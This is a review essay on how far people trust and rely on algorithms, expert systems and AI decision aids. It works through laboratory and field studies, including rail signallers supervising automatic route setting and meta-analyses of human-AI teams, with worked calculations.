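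In a laboratory study, participants could use an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Among people who had also read that algorithms can create music and understand emotions, reliance was 0.40 and 0.36, respectively, and the researchers concluded that the framing no longer had an effect. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* also reports that an ad for an algorithmic dating advice service drew more clicks when it described "objective, quantifiable data" as the best way to choose a date than when it was neutral.

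These results would support the trust link if objective tasks were skill- or rule-based and subjective ones were knowledge-based. Giving directions fits the rule-based level fairly well. But a new calculation in theoretical physics is objective, and it is knowledge-based for nearly everyone. Picking a film is subjective, yet few people reason from a mental model to do it.

Intuitive judgements are arguably closer to Rasmussen's skill-based level than to his knowledge-based one, because they come quickly and people often cannot explain them. If so, people trusted algorithms least near the skill-based end of the scale, the opposite of the usual prediction. The resemblance is loose, though, because warming to a stranger is not a practised movement like steering. In the stock index study, only the description of the task changed, so the participants must have been responding to their beliefs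 about the task.

Castelo and colleagues also found that evidence that an algorithm performs better may not persuade people when they see the task as subjective. For these tasks, at least, distrust does not seem to come only from having seen aids make more mistakes.

### Choosing an adviser and following one

Hertz and Wiese (2019), in *Good advice is beyond all price*, studied how people choose an adviser separately from whether they follow its advice, two decisions that most experiments combine. Participants did a social or an analytical task and could get advice from a human, a robot or a computer. Those who had to choose an adviser before they knew the task chose the human most often, while those who knew the task first chose the adviser that seemed to suit it. Once people had the advice, how often they complied did not generally depend on whether the adviser suited the task.

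For many decision aids, compliance is the more relevant result. After the engines fail, a pilot only decides whether to follow the landing planner the airline has already installed, rather than choosing between the planner and a human expert.

We can infer little about a task's level in Rasmussen's scheme from whether it is social or analytical. Among social tasks, most adults recognise an angry face without thinking, but they may have to reason carefully to settle a quarrel between two people they hardly know. Analytical tasks likewise range from routine arithmetic to diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before.

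People may be judging whether the machine has what the task seems to need. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a law article, argues that most experiments on algorithm aversion have the person and the algorithm do exactly the same task, which rarely happens in practice. An algorithm that replaces an official may leave out a variable the official would have considered, or lack the official's discretion. The article's own study found that people responded to this kind of perceived mismatch. If people do judge machines this way, task category could affect trust, but only to the extent that they believe machines lack what knowledge-based tasks require. For example, a chess player who has lost to a computer for years is unlikely to believe that machines lack what chess requires.

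### When the question gets harder

Difficulty looks like a better stand-in for Rasmussen's levels, because people usually find knowledge-based work harder than routine work. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and then gave a second estimate. The advice differed only in its label, which attributed it either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people.

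Bogert and colleagues measured reliance by the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 200, is told 300 and changes the estimate to 250, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

In the first experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's. Harder photographs raised the weight on the crowd's advice by about 0.13, and raised the weight on the algorithm's advice by 0.036 more than that. This extra increase was 0.038 in the second experiment and 0.037 in the third. It is small, and each result is only modestly convincing (p-values between 0.028 and 0.037), but it was almost the same size in all three preregistered experiments.

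In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the correct number. People gave this bad advice less weight, so they evidently had some sense of when the advice was wrong. The reduction was larger for the algorithm (over 14 percentage points) than for the crowd (11 points).

People relied more on the algorithm when the task was harder, contrary to the usual prediction. But estimating a larger crowd from a photograph is at most a rule-based task. The viewer may stop estimating at a glance and start using a rule, such as counting one corner and multiplying. The experiments varied difficulty only within the skill- and rule-based levels, so they did not test knowledge-based tasks, where people have no rule to apply.

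Participants relied more on the algorithm for hard questions, but they did not necessarily trust it more. They were less confident in their own answers to these questions, which would make any advice more attractive. This probably explains most of the increase, since reliance on the crowd's advice rose too. The small extra increase for the algorithm could mean that people expected it to do better on a hard picture, or that they expected other people to do worse. Bogert and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

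The same group has tested other kinds of task. University of Georgia's *Works well with robots?* reports that people were more likely to trust an algorithm's advice than another person's when finding the shortest route between points on a map. This task resembles Cummings's path-planning example, so it counts as rule-based. Schecter, who led the work, said people trust a computer more when the task is more analytical.

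### A puzzle with no rule

The group's other task is closer to the knowledge-based level. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* (Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter, 2022), 154 people each solved 18 puzzles from the remote associates test. A typical puzzle gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). People changed 31% of their answers after advice labelled as an algorithm's and 18% after advice labelled as a crowd's. They also became more confident with the algorithm. The researchers had thought people might reject an algorithm's suggestions because creative tasks seem subjective.

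The researchers also warn that people advised by the algorithm were less likely to end up with the right answer. The numbers in their paper suggest a different explanation. The table shows the final accuracy they report, rounded, and three rows calculated from their counts of changed answers.

| | Algorithm's advice | Crowd's advice |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answer right | 67% | 80% |
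| Changed the answer when it was right | 6% | 3% |
| Changed the answer when it was wrong | 68% | 60% |

The algorithm group was already 14 points less accurate than the other group before it received advice on each puzzle. Advice then raised its accuracy by about 8 points, compared with about 7 for the other group. The algorithm group may have had weaker solvers by chance, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard at first. Either way, the group's lower final accuracy is not good evidence that the algorithm's advice misled people.

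The imbalance also explains part of the difference in how often people changed their answers, because people with more wrong answers have more to change. When the researchers controlled for whether the first answer was right, among other things, the odds of a change were still 1.9 times as high with the algorithm. So people probably did prefer the algorithm's advice, but the preference is weaker than the unadjusted rates of 31% and 18% suggest.

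Finding the missing word is not a rule-based task, because nobody has a stored procedure for it. It is an odd example of knowledge-based behaviour, though, because the answer often comes to mind suddenly, without a plan or a mental model. Although the task is creative, it is not subjective by Castelo and colleagues' definition, because each puzzle has a correct answer.

### Pacemakers and weather radios

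*Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) compared areas of life instead of types of thinking. The researchers surveyed 146 US military cadets, university students and adults with an average age of about 70. Participants read 16 short stories about automation in consumer electronics, banking, transport or health, and the researchers measured their trust in it. The automation was reliable in half of the stories and unreliable in the other half, and it either supplied information or made and carried out a decision.

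In one story, a pacemaker adjusts a woman's heart rate to her activity, and she has had no trouble in the six months since surgery. In another, a rancher sets a weather radio to warn him of storms within 15 miles, but it sounds an alarm for a storm more than 500 miles away.

Trust depended on a combination of the domain, the automation's reliability, whether it informed or decided, and who was reading, so no single ranking of the four domains would hold for everyone and every kind of automation. A designer could not conclude, for example, that people simply trust health technology less than banking technology.

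An aid's domain is a poor guide to which of Rasmussen's levels its task belongs to. The pacemaker continuously matches its output to a measurement, much as a person does in skill-based work. A system for diagnosing rare diseases would also be a health aid, but its task would be knowledge-based for most people. The weather radio's task is rule-based because it checks a condition.

The study also used one story for each of its 16 combinations, so the effect of the domain is hard to separate from the effect of the particular story. Differences in familiarity further complicate comparisons between domains. In an earlier survey that Pak and colleagues cite, younger adults scored 1.26 out of 2 for familiarity with consumer electronics and 0.35 for health technology. Participants only read about the automation, so the study measured the trust they stated and not whether they would rely on it.

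### Language models as advisers

People have more experience of capable machines than they did in 2019, and newer studies have found much less evidence that people are averse to using them for subjective tasks. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct. Some participants got objective questions with clear mathematical answers, and others got questions that called for judgement about policy or uncertain outcomes. The answers were labelled as coming from economists or AI chatbots, or had no label.

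Antoniou begins with a model of why people might mark down an algorithm whose answer looks as good as a person's:

aversion = w(μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

Here μ_H and μ_A are the average abilities that people expect of humans and algorithms, and c_H and c_A are how much they dislike endorsing each. The weight w is large when people cannot easily judge the answer itself and must rely on their expectations, and it shrinks towards zero as the quality of the answer becomes obvious. If people avoid algorithms because they expect them to be less able, the aversion should be strongest on subjective questions and fade on objective ones. If they simply dislike algorithms, the aversion should be equally strong on both kinds of question.

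Antoniou found no significant aversion to algorithms on either subjective or objective questions. On subjective questions, answers labelled as human did not get significantly more approval (p = 0.418), and the gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question (p = 0.440). On objective questions, a statistical test confirmed only that any difference in the share of answers approved was within 15 percentage points, so a mild aversion could have gone unnoticed.

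Both sets of questions required most members of the public to reason about economics, so Antoniou probably compared two kinds of knowledge-based task. The "subjective" questions were also less subjective than choosing a partner, because at least 70% of the economists consulted agreed on each answer. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct verdict, which gave them a reason to be honest, but judging an answer is not quite the same as relying on it.

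*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers far more tasks. Its 1,500 participants each worked through ten of thirty common decision problems from economics and related fields, producing about 10,000 exchanges with a language model. The researchers compared the tasks on "convergence", an outcome based on people's decisions, not their ratings of trust. They found no significant difference between objective and subjective tasks, moral and non-moral ones, strategic and non-strategic ones, or complex and simple ones (p > 0.30 for each comparison). A modest difference would be hard to detect with only thirty tasks.

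The comparison between complex and simple tasks is the closest to Rasmussen's levels, but a complex task can still follow rules, as filling in a long tax form does. Researchers could have raters label the thirty tasks by level and then repeat the comparison, which would be the closest yet to a direct test of whether task category affects reliance.

On this evidence, the pattern that Castelo and colleagues reported has weakened. Antoniou also cites a 2024 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little aversion to algorithms in finance or dating, the two areas in the 2019 advertisements. One possible reason is that many people have now seen a chatbot do things like create music and understand emotions. In the laboratory study of the stock index, participants lost most of their reluctance after reading that algorithms can do these things. However, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*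 (2026), which studies how people choose between AI advisers, still cites research suggesting that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks.

For one moral decision, the preference has even reversed, at least in people's ratings. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots had offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, which may explain the ratings. Donations did not differ between the three groups, however, so a conclusion about whether people now trust machines more on moral questions could depend on whether it is based on ratings or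 donations.

Stated trust and reliance are usually related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and how often they followed an AI's recommendations. The scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. The same paper reports negative correlations for its separate explanation groups, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

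Reliance can also vary between tasks that both require reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested ways to help people recognise an AI's errors. Showing the AI's predicted probabilities seemed to work best on visual puzzles, while written explanations from a language model worked best on verbal logic problems. Most people would have to reason through either kind of problem, so a designer could not use the knowledge-based label to choose which help to provide.

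For the most subjective questions, it is unclear what well-calibrated trust would be. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes people asking language models for verdicts on personal matters, and notes that most research on overreliance uses tasks where an answer can turn out to be wrong. If someone asks a chatbot whether to end a relationship and follows its advice, researchers can record the reliance but have no agreed answer to score it against.

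## How far do people trust expert systems and planning aids?

The builders of early expert systems mostly tested whether their programs gave the right answers. For example, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, compared MYCIN with clinicians at choosing drugs for acute infectious meningitis before anyone had identified the microbe. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, argued that a program could do well on such a test and still be a poor decision aid, because the test leaves out the person who has to decide whether to believe the answer.

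### An answer to accept or reject

Woods, then a researcher at the engineering company Westinghouse, described a session with an imaginary expert system. The user starts the program, finds the data it needs and types them in. The program gives a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. This leaves the user to gather data for the machine and filter out its bad answers.

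Filtering is difficult because the user is responsible for the outcome but has taken little part in reaching the answer. Woods quotes a complaint about programs that lay out computer chips. When the program leaves five wires unconnected, the engineer is supposed to fix them without knowing why it put everything else where it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem. Woods feared that users in this position would either reject everything the machine recommended or accept everything because the consequences of wrongly overriding it were too serious.

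Some designers treated users' reluctance as a fault in the users. Woods cites a proposal to let doctors enter the facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. This might make doctors trust the program more without giving them a better reason to trust it.

The landing planner example can show how much filtering matters. Suppose again that the planner recommends a sound site in 80% of emergencies, and that pilots deciding alone choose one in 70%. For simplicity, suppose also that pilots who reject a recommendation choose a sound site themselves 70% of the time, whether or not the planner's site was sound.

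| What the pilot rejects | Sound choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| 30% of good recommendations and 30% of bad ones | 77% |
| 30% of good recommendations and 50% of bad ones | 79.8% |
| 10% of good recommendations and 50% of bad ones | 84.6% |

A pilot who rejects recommendations at random would do better to accept them all. Even a pilot who rejects half of the bad ones gains nothing if they also reject 30% of the good ones. With these figures, trusting the aid less helps only if the pilot is more than 1.7 times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one.

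According to Woods, researchers in 1985 knew very little about how well people could do this. A rule-based expert system could at least list the rules it had used, although Woods had met commercial developers who were reluctant to show them in case competitors copied the system. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that many newer radiology aids rely on deep learning, so their logic is less transparent than a set of rules, and that they typically give the doctor only a result.

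### Who agrees with an expert system?

People may trust an expert system partly because it is a computer. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) found in *Persuasiveness of expert systems* that 84 people judged expert systems to be more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that these participants, who were considering logic problems, also agreed more with an argument when it was attributed to an expert system.

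In a second experiment, reported in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), the system's advice was wrong. Thirty-six people agreed with it every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed experienced less mental effort, remembered less afterwards and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system. This fits the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people who do not weigh an argument closely go by cues such as who is making it.

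The result does not prove that people agreed because they made little effort. Dijkstra compared people by what they had done, and agreeing may itself save effort, since someone who disagrees has to work out what is wrong. Logg and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people still preferred the algorithm after seeing it err. But if Dijkstra is right that many of them barely studied the advice, they may not have noticed the errors. In Rasmussen's terms, they would have been following a rule (do what the system says) even where a case called for reasoning.

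Specialists who examine the advice closely can be much less generous. In another evaluation of MYCIN, experts studied its treatment plans for 15 cases and gave it an approval rating of just under 75%. They knew they were judging a program, and they may have held it to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. They also knew enough to find fault with a plan.

People may also avoid an expert system whose advice they would accept if they saw it. *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system* describes two experiments with ADGAME, a system that advised players of a competitive business game. When players could choose whether to use the system, they were considerably reluctant to do so. An experiment like Dijkstra's cannot detect this reluctance because it shows everyone the advice.

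Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An extension of the theory of technology dominance*, recall that large professional services firms once promoted expert systems as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise, but had almost entirely abandoned them about a decade later. This doesn't show that staff distrusted the systems, since a firm can drop a system its staff trust if it costs too much or helps too little.

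AI has since returned to advisory work. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) suggests that the presence of an AI system may change how clients judge a human adviser's credibility and responsibility, even if they never use the system themselves, but says the effects are still unclear.

### When people cannot see for themselves

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested whether an aid's reputation matters more when users have trouble checking its advice. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether an enemy target was present. A detection aid gave a confidence level that a target was present. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced, and others that it was obsolete.

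When the images were clear, the description made no significant difference. When they were poor, students who had been told the aid was advanced reported more targets at the two higher levels of confidence. The table gives the averages for poor images, out of 24 images at each level.

| Aid's stated confidence | Images with a target | Targets reported with the "expert" aid | Targets reported with the "novice" aid |
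|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| 25% | 6 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

Following the "expert" more often was sometimes the right choice. Someone who could see nothing in an image should report a target whenever the aid was 75% confident, because that answer would be right 18 times out of 24. At 50% confidence, the aid's message gave no reason to favour either answer, yet students with the "expert" aid reported a target in 68% of the images that had none, compared with 58% for those with the "novice".

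Spotting a target in one second is closer to skill-based work than to reasoning. The kind of task was the same with clear and poor images, but the students could see less for themselves in the poor ones. The sample was small and the difference at 75% confidence only just reached significance (p = 0.05), but the result fits Dijkstra's idea that people rely on the source when they do not examine the content. Dijkstra's participants apparently made little effort to examine it, whereas the students could not see much in the poor images.

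### Do people and planning aids do better together?

Woods proposed judging a decision aid by whether the person and the machine together do better than either could alone. Two laboratory studies of planning aids allow this comparison, and their results differ.

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 100 young adults played a military commander. A map showed three enemy units, several friendly ones and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit to engage it. They had learned explicit criteria, such as prioritizing the friendly unit closest to an enemy, so the task was clearly rule-based. An aid recommended a pairing, and participants could press a button to see the distances it was based on.

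| | No aid | Aid always right | Aid right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 83% | 94% | 89% |
| Accuracy if they had always followed the aid | – | 100% | 80% |

With the imperfect aid, participants did better than they had alone and better than the aid did on its own, so they must have caught many of its errors. Practice may account for some of the gain, because everyone did the unaided trials first.

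The aid still misled people when it was wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues report that participants were slower and less accurate on those trials. A rough calculation suggests that they chose correctly about 69% of the time when the aid's recommendation was bad, compared with 83% when they had no aid. This assumes that they were as accurate on the imperfect aid's good recommendations as they had been with the perfect aid. People can therefore gain from an aid overall and still do worse when it fails than they would without one.

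Checking the recommendations seems to have protected some participants. The researchers had chosen people with two different genetic profiles, and the group that checked more often was also more accurate when the advice was wrong. The genetic finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. But the link between checking and accuracy makes sense here, because participants could see the distances with one click and knew the criteria.

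The weather-hazard aid tested in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (Parmar and Thomas, 2020) gave its users much less to check. The tool is meant for pilots of small aircraft, but the 324 people in the analysis were university students. They looked at radar images of severe storms and judged whether a flight path would stay at least 20 nautical miles from dangerous weather for the next 45 minutes. Some saw only the radar, while others also saw a simulated tool's estimate of the probability that the path would come too close. The tool had one of three levels of accuracy. Nobody told its users which level they had, so they had to learn how accurate it was by seeing what the storms did.

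Parmar and Thomas measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the path met the hazard, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If a tool gives 80% for a path that does meet the hazard, it scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on that path. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. For the students, the score used their confidence in each decision.

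| Tool | Tool's Brier score | Students' Brier score in the test | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (radar only) | – | 0.24 | 4.16 |
| As accurate as current forecasts | 0.18 | 0.22 | 4.02 |
| Moderately better | 0.09 | 0.16 | 4.57 |
| Much better | 0.04 | 0.12 | 4.58 |

Students trusted the two more accurate tools more than the least accurate one. All four groups judged the same flight paths, so the kind of task cannot explain this difference. This is fairly direct evidence that trust responds to an aid's performance, but trust did not closely follow accuracy. It was practically the same for the two better tools, although one had less than half the error of the other. Students who had only the radar were presumably rating the radar display itself, and no tool was trusted significantly more than that. The ratings may be imprecise, because many students skipped the questions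 about distrust, which did not suit a tool that gives probabilities.

The students' scores improved with the tool's accuracy, so they did rely on it. But every group with a tool did worse than the tool's own probabilities, which means that, by Woods's standard, adding the person made the result worse.

One likely reason for the contrast with the command task is that the commanders had more to contribute. They were right 83% of the time without help and could check the aid against rules they knew. The students with only the radar scored 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time, so their departures from the tool's estimate mostly added error. Beginners have no simple rule for predicting a storm's path from a few images, so the task is closer to knowledge-based work. The comparison is loose, however, because one study scored choices and the other scored confidence, and the aids gave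 people different information.

Workload can change trust too, even when the task stays the same. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human gave conflicting advice. Trust in the tool fell as workload rose, while trust in the human rose with perceived risk. Reliance does not always fall with trust, and a busy operator may use an aid more despite trusting it less. In earlier experiments with simulated pasteurisation plants, operators turned to automatic control when they could no longer manage by hand, even if the automation was unreliable.

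### Signallers and automatic route setting

People at work usually have years to learn what an aid can do, which laboratory studies cannot reproduce. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied British rail signallers who supervised Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which should go first when some are late. When signallers think they can do better, they step in by setting a route before ARS does, stopping it from acting on one stretch of track or turning it off.

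The 21 signallers who answered the questionnaire had all used ARS for at least five years. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, and strongly disagreed that it did so when services were disrupted. Most considered it less competent than themselves. On average, they were neutral about the statement "I trust ARS", though three strongly disagreed.

In normal running, signallers mostly do rule-based work, following the timetable and established priorities. Serious disruption can require a new plan that no rule supplies, which is knowledge-based work. The ratings therefore match the usual prediction better than any of the laboratory results. However, the signallers were rating performance, and they had watched ARS in both conditions for years. They may have rated it lower in disruption simply because it performed badly there. Balfe and colleagues did not measure how often its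 decisions were right, so the study cannot separate the effect of task level from that of performance.

The neutral answers about overall trust are also ambiguous. A signaller might choose the middle of the scale because they trust ARS moderately all the time, or because they trust it fully on a normal day and hardly at all during disruption. Balfe and colleagues think signallers may well learn when to trust the system. They point out that ARS would then help signallers least when they were busiest.

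The researchers also watched signallers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average, they spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening. Only one chose not to use ARS. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and the state of the railway explained little of this variation. One man was observed twice at the same workstation, on days when everything was running smoothly, and he intervened much more on one day than the other.

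Signallers who intervened little reported more trust in ARS than those who intervened often. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly between the two groups. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than competence for trust in real safety-critical systems, unlike in laboratory studies such as Muir and Moray's.

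The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The comparison involved only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened often. The researchers compared answers to 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity, so about three comparisons would have been significant by chance. Nine were significant, seven of them for intervention.

A simpler possible reason why competence did not distinguish the groups is that all the signallers agreed ARS was good in normal running, and services ran normally or nearly so during most of the observations. This shared belief could not explain why some signallers intervened more than others. Competence could still be the reason nearly all of them left ARS switched on. To test this, researchers would have to watch signallers during serious disruption, when they thought the system did badly.

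Understanding may have mattered because ARS does not show which route it is about to set. Signallers who can predict its choice can intervene only when it is likely to go wrong, while others have to wait and see or set the route first to be safe. However, the study cannot establish the direction of cause, and some signallers who intervened often may have been correcting real mistakes.

### Plans with more than one right answer

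A signaller can see whether a train was delayed, but in other control rooms it is harder to judge whether a plan was good. Power-grid operators have to prepare for the sudden loss of any single piece of equipment, which could push other parts of the grid past their safe limits. At present they use set procedures and their own experience, so the work is rule-based until a problem arises that neither covers.

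*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test an early AI tool that recommends actions to operators. The researchers combined a trust questionnaire with interviews, records of performance in a simulator, and heart rate measurements to estimate mental effort. They tried the method on one participant, which is enough to find problems with the method but not to learn how far operators trust such a tool.

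The researchers' scoring system shows why trust in a planning aid can be hard to calibrate. More than one set of actions may solve the same problem, so they could not just mark a plan right or wrong. They measured how long the operator took, how many changes they made to the grid and how far equipment remained outside its limits. An operator who tries a recommendation in the simulator can see whether it brings the grid back within its limits, but may not know whether a quicker plan with fewer changes would have worked as well.

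## Which other factors predict trust and reliance?

The military commanders improved on their aid while the students judging storms did worse than theirs, probably in part because the two groups differed in how well they could do the task unaided. The gap between the aid's accuracy and the user's is therefore an alternative to task category for predicting when people *should* rely on an aid. Whether they actually do may depend more on their self-confidence, the errors they have seen the aid make, and its design.

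### Two aids in one category

Suppose an insurance office uses two aids. One picks the policy clause that covers a claim. The other uses photographs of damaged cars to assign each car to a repair band from a written chart. Both tasks are rule-based for an experienced clerk. The first aid is right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a clerk working alone. The second is right 65% of the time, compared with 85% for the clerk.

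In every hundred cases, a clerk who always follows the first decision aid gets 20 more right, while one who always follows the second gets 20 more wrong. A manager who knew only that both tasks were rule-based would have no reason to give different advice about the two aids, so the advice would be bad for one of them.

The clerk could also check each recommendation. Suppose a check always shows whether a recommendation is wrong, but not what the right answer is. When it is wrong, the clerk decides alone and is right as often as usual. With the first aid, the clerk gets 90 cases right by following the recommendations, plus 70% of the other 10, for a total of 97. With the second, the total is 65 plus 85% of 35, or 94.75.

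But checking takes time. If a wrong decision costs the office £100 and a check costs £8, checking a hundred recommendations costs as much as eight wrong decisions.

| Cases right out of 100 | Policy clauses | Damage photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 70 | 85 |
| Always following the aid | 90 | 65 |
| Checking every recommendation | 97 | 94.75 |
| The same, minus checks at £8 each | 89 | 86.75 |
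| The same, minus checks at £12 each | 85 | 82.75 |

At £8 a check, the clerk should follow the first aid without checking and check everything from the second. At £12, checking is not worthwhile for either aid, so the clerk should follow the first and ignore the second. So an aid that is worse than its user can still be useful if checking it is cheap. However, the example overstates the value of checking, because real checks miss some errors and a case that misleads the aid may well mislead the clerk too.

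### When do people and AI beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

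To see whether this holds more widely, they combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. Researchers usually consider a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
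| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … on creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a large difference to the result. Results also differed significantly (p = 0.006) between decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. However, only 34 of the results came from creation tasks.

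Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor in a separate regression, so they did not test whether task type still mattered once relative ability was taken into account. Relative ability could in principle explain the whole difference between decision and creation tasks. Suppose that g is always 0.46 when the person is better and −0.54 when the AI is better, whatever the task. If, hypothetically, the AI were better in 73% of decision results and 27% of creation results, the averages would be −0.27 and 0.19, as in the table. The averages alone therefore cannot establish a separate effect of task type.

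The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) makes this explanation more plausible. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, and AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The strongest predictor of how much AI helped was whether the person or the AI was better alone. The AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. Task type and relative ability therefore overlap, and the team warns that its separate regressions cannot isolate the effect of either one. People also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

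Decision and creation tasks do not correspond to Rasmussen's skill, rule and knowledge levels, so neither analysis could test those levels. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses has a fixed set of options but may have to reason from knowledge, and someone writing a standard letter creates a text by following rules. Both analyses also measured performance, which depends on how people use an aid but does not show how much they trust it.

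### Trust compared with self-confidence

Most users don't know how accurate they or their aids are, so they have to compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves. John Lee (1992) studied this comparison in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, using a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. His model followed each operator's trust and self-confidence over time and allowed for a personal bias towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers.

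Later results are much weaker. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations between trust and reliance from earlier studies and got 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. In her own experiment, people looked for hostile ships on a screen and could choose whether to have an automated aid. Trust alone correlated with that choice at 0.12. Trust minus self-confidence correlated with it at 0.32, which still leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained.

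Differences in method explain part of the apparent contradiction between the two sets of results. Lee's model followed the same operators through many trials and included their individual biases, so it could account for a person who nearly always preferred manual control. Patton's correlations tested whether a few ratings predicted differences between people.

Patton's experiment also shows how much reliance can change while the kind of task stays the same. One group worked with 2 ships and then 15, and another with 28 and then 15. The two ends of each range for 15 ships are the averages for these two groups.

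| Ships on the screen | Accuracy | Trust in the aid | Self-confidence | Chose to use the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 3.20 | 3.31 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 3.21–3.34 | 2.31–2.43 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 3.49 | 2.17 | 83% |

As the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, trust hardly changed, but self-confidence dropped and far more people chose the aid. In a regression, both self-confidence and the number of ships predicted the choice, so lower self-confidence did not account for the whole increase.

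Difficulty seems to matter less when people do not notice that they are doing worse. In another of Patton's experiments, people matched barcodes while also deciding when to dispatch trucks, with advice from an aid on the dispatching. Harder barcodes reduced their accuracy at both tasks but did not significantly change their self-confidence in dispatching trucks or their use of the aid. People are also only moderately good at judging their own performance. In the ship experiment, self-confidence correlated with unaided performance at 0.34, so some people will turn down an aid that would have helped them, even if they judge the aid correctly.

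### What users see the aid get wrong

An aid's reliability affects both trust and reliance. Patton found that both consistently rose with reliability in studies that varied it. In one of these studies, changing only what people believed about the aid's reliability had the same effect. Students in the weather-hazard study also trusted the more accurate tools more. In Rehman's *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* (2026), a survey of 345 users, those who considered their system reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it intended to keep relying on it. However, all the answers came from one questionnaire, so a general liking for the system could have raised every rating.

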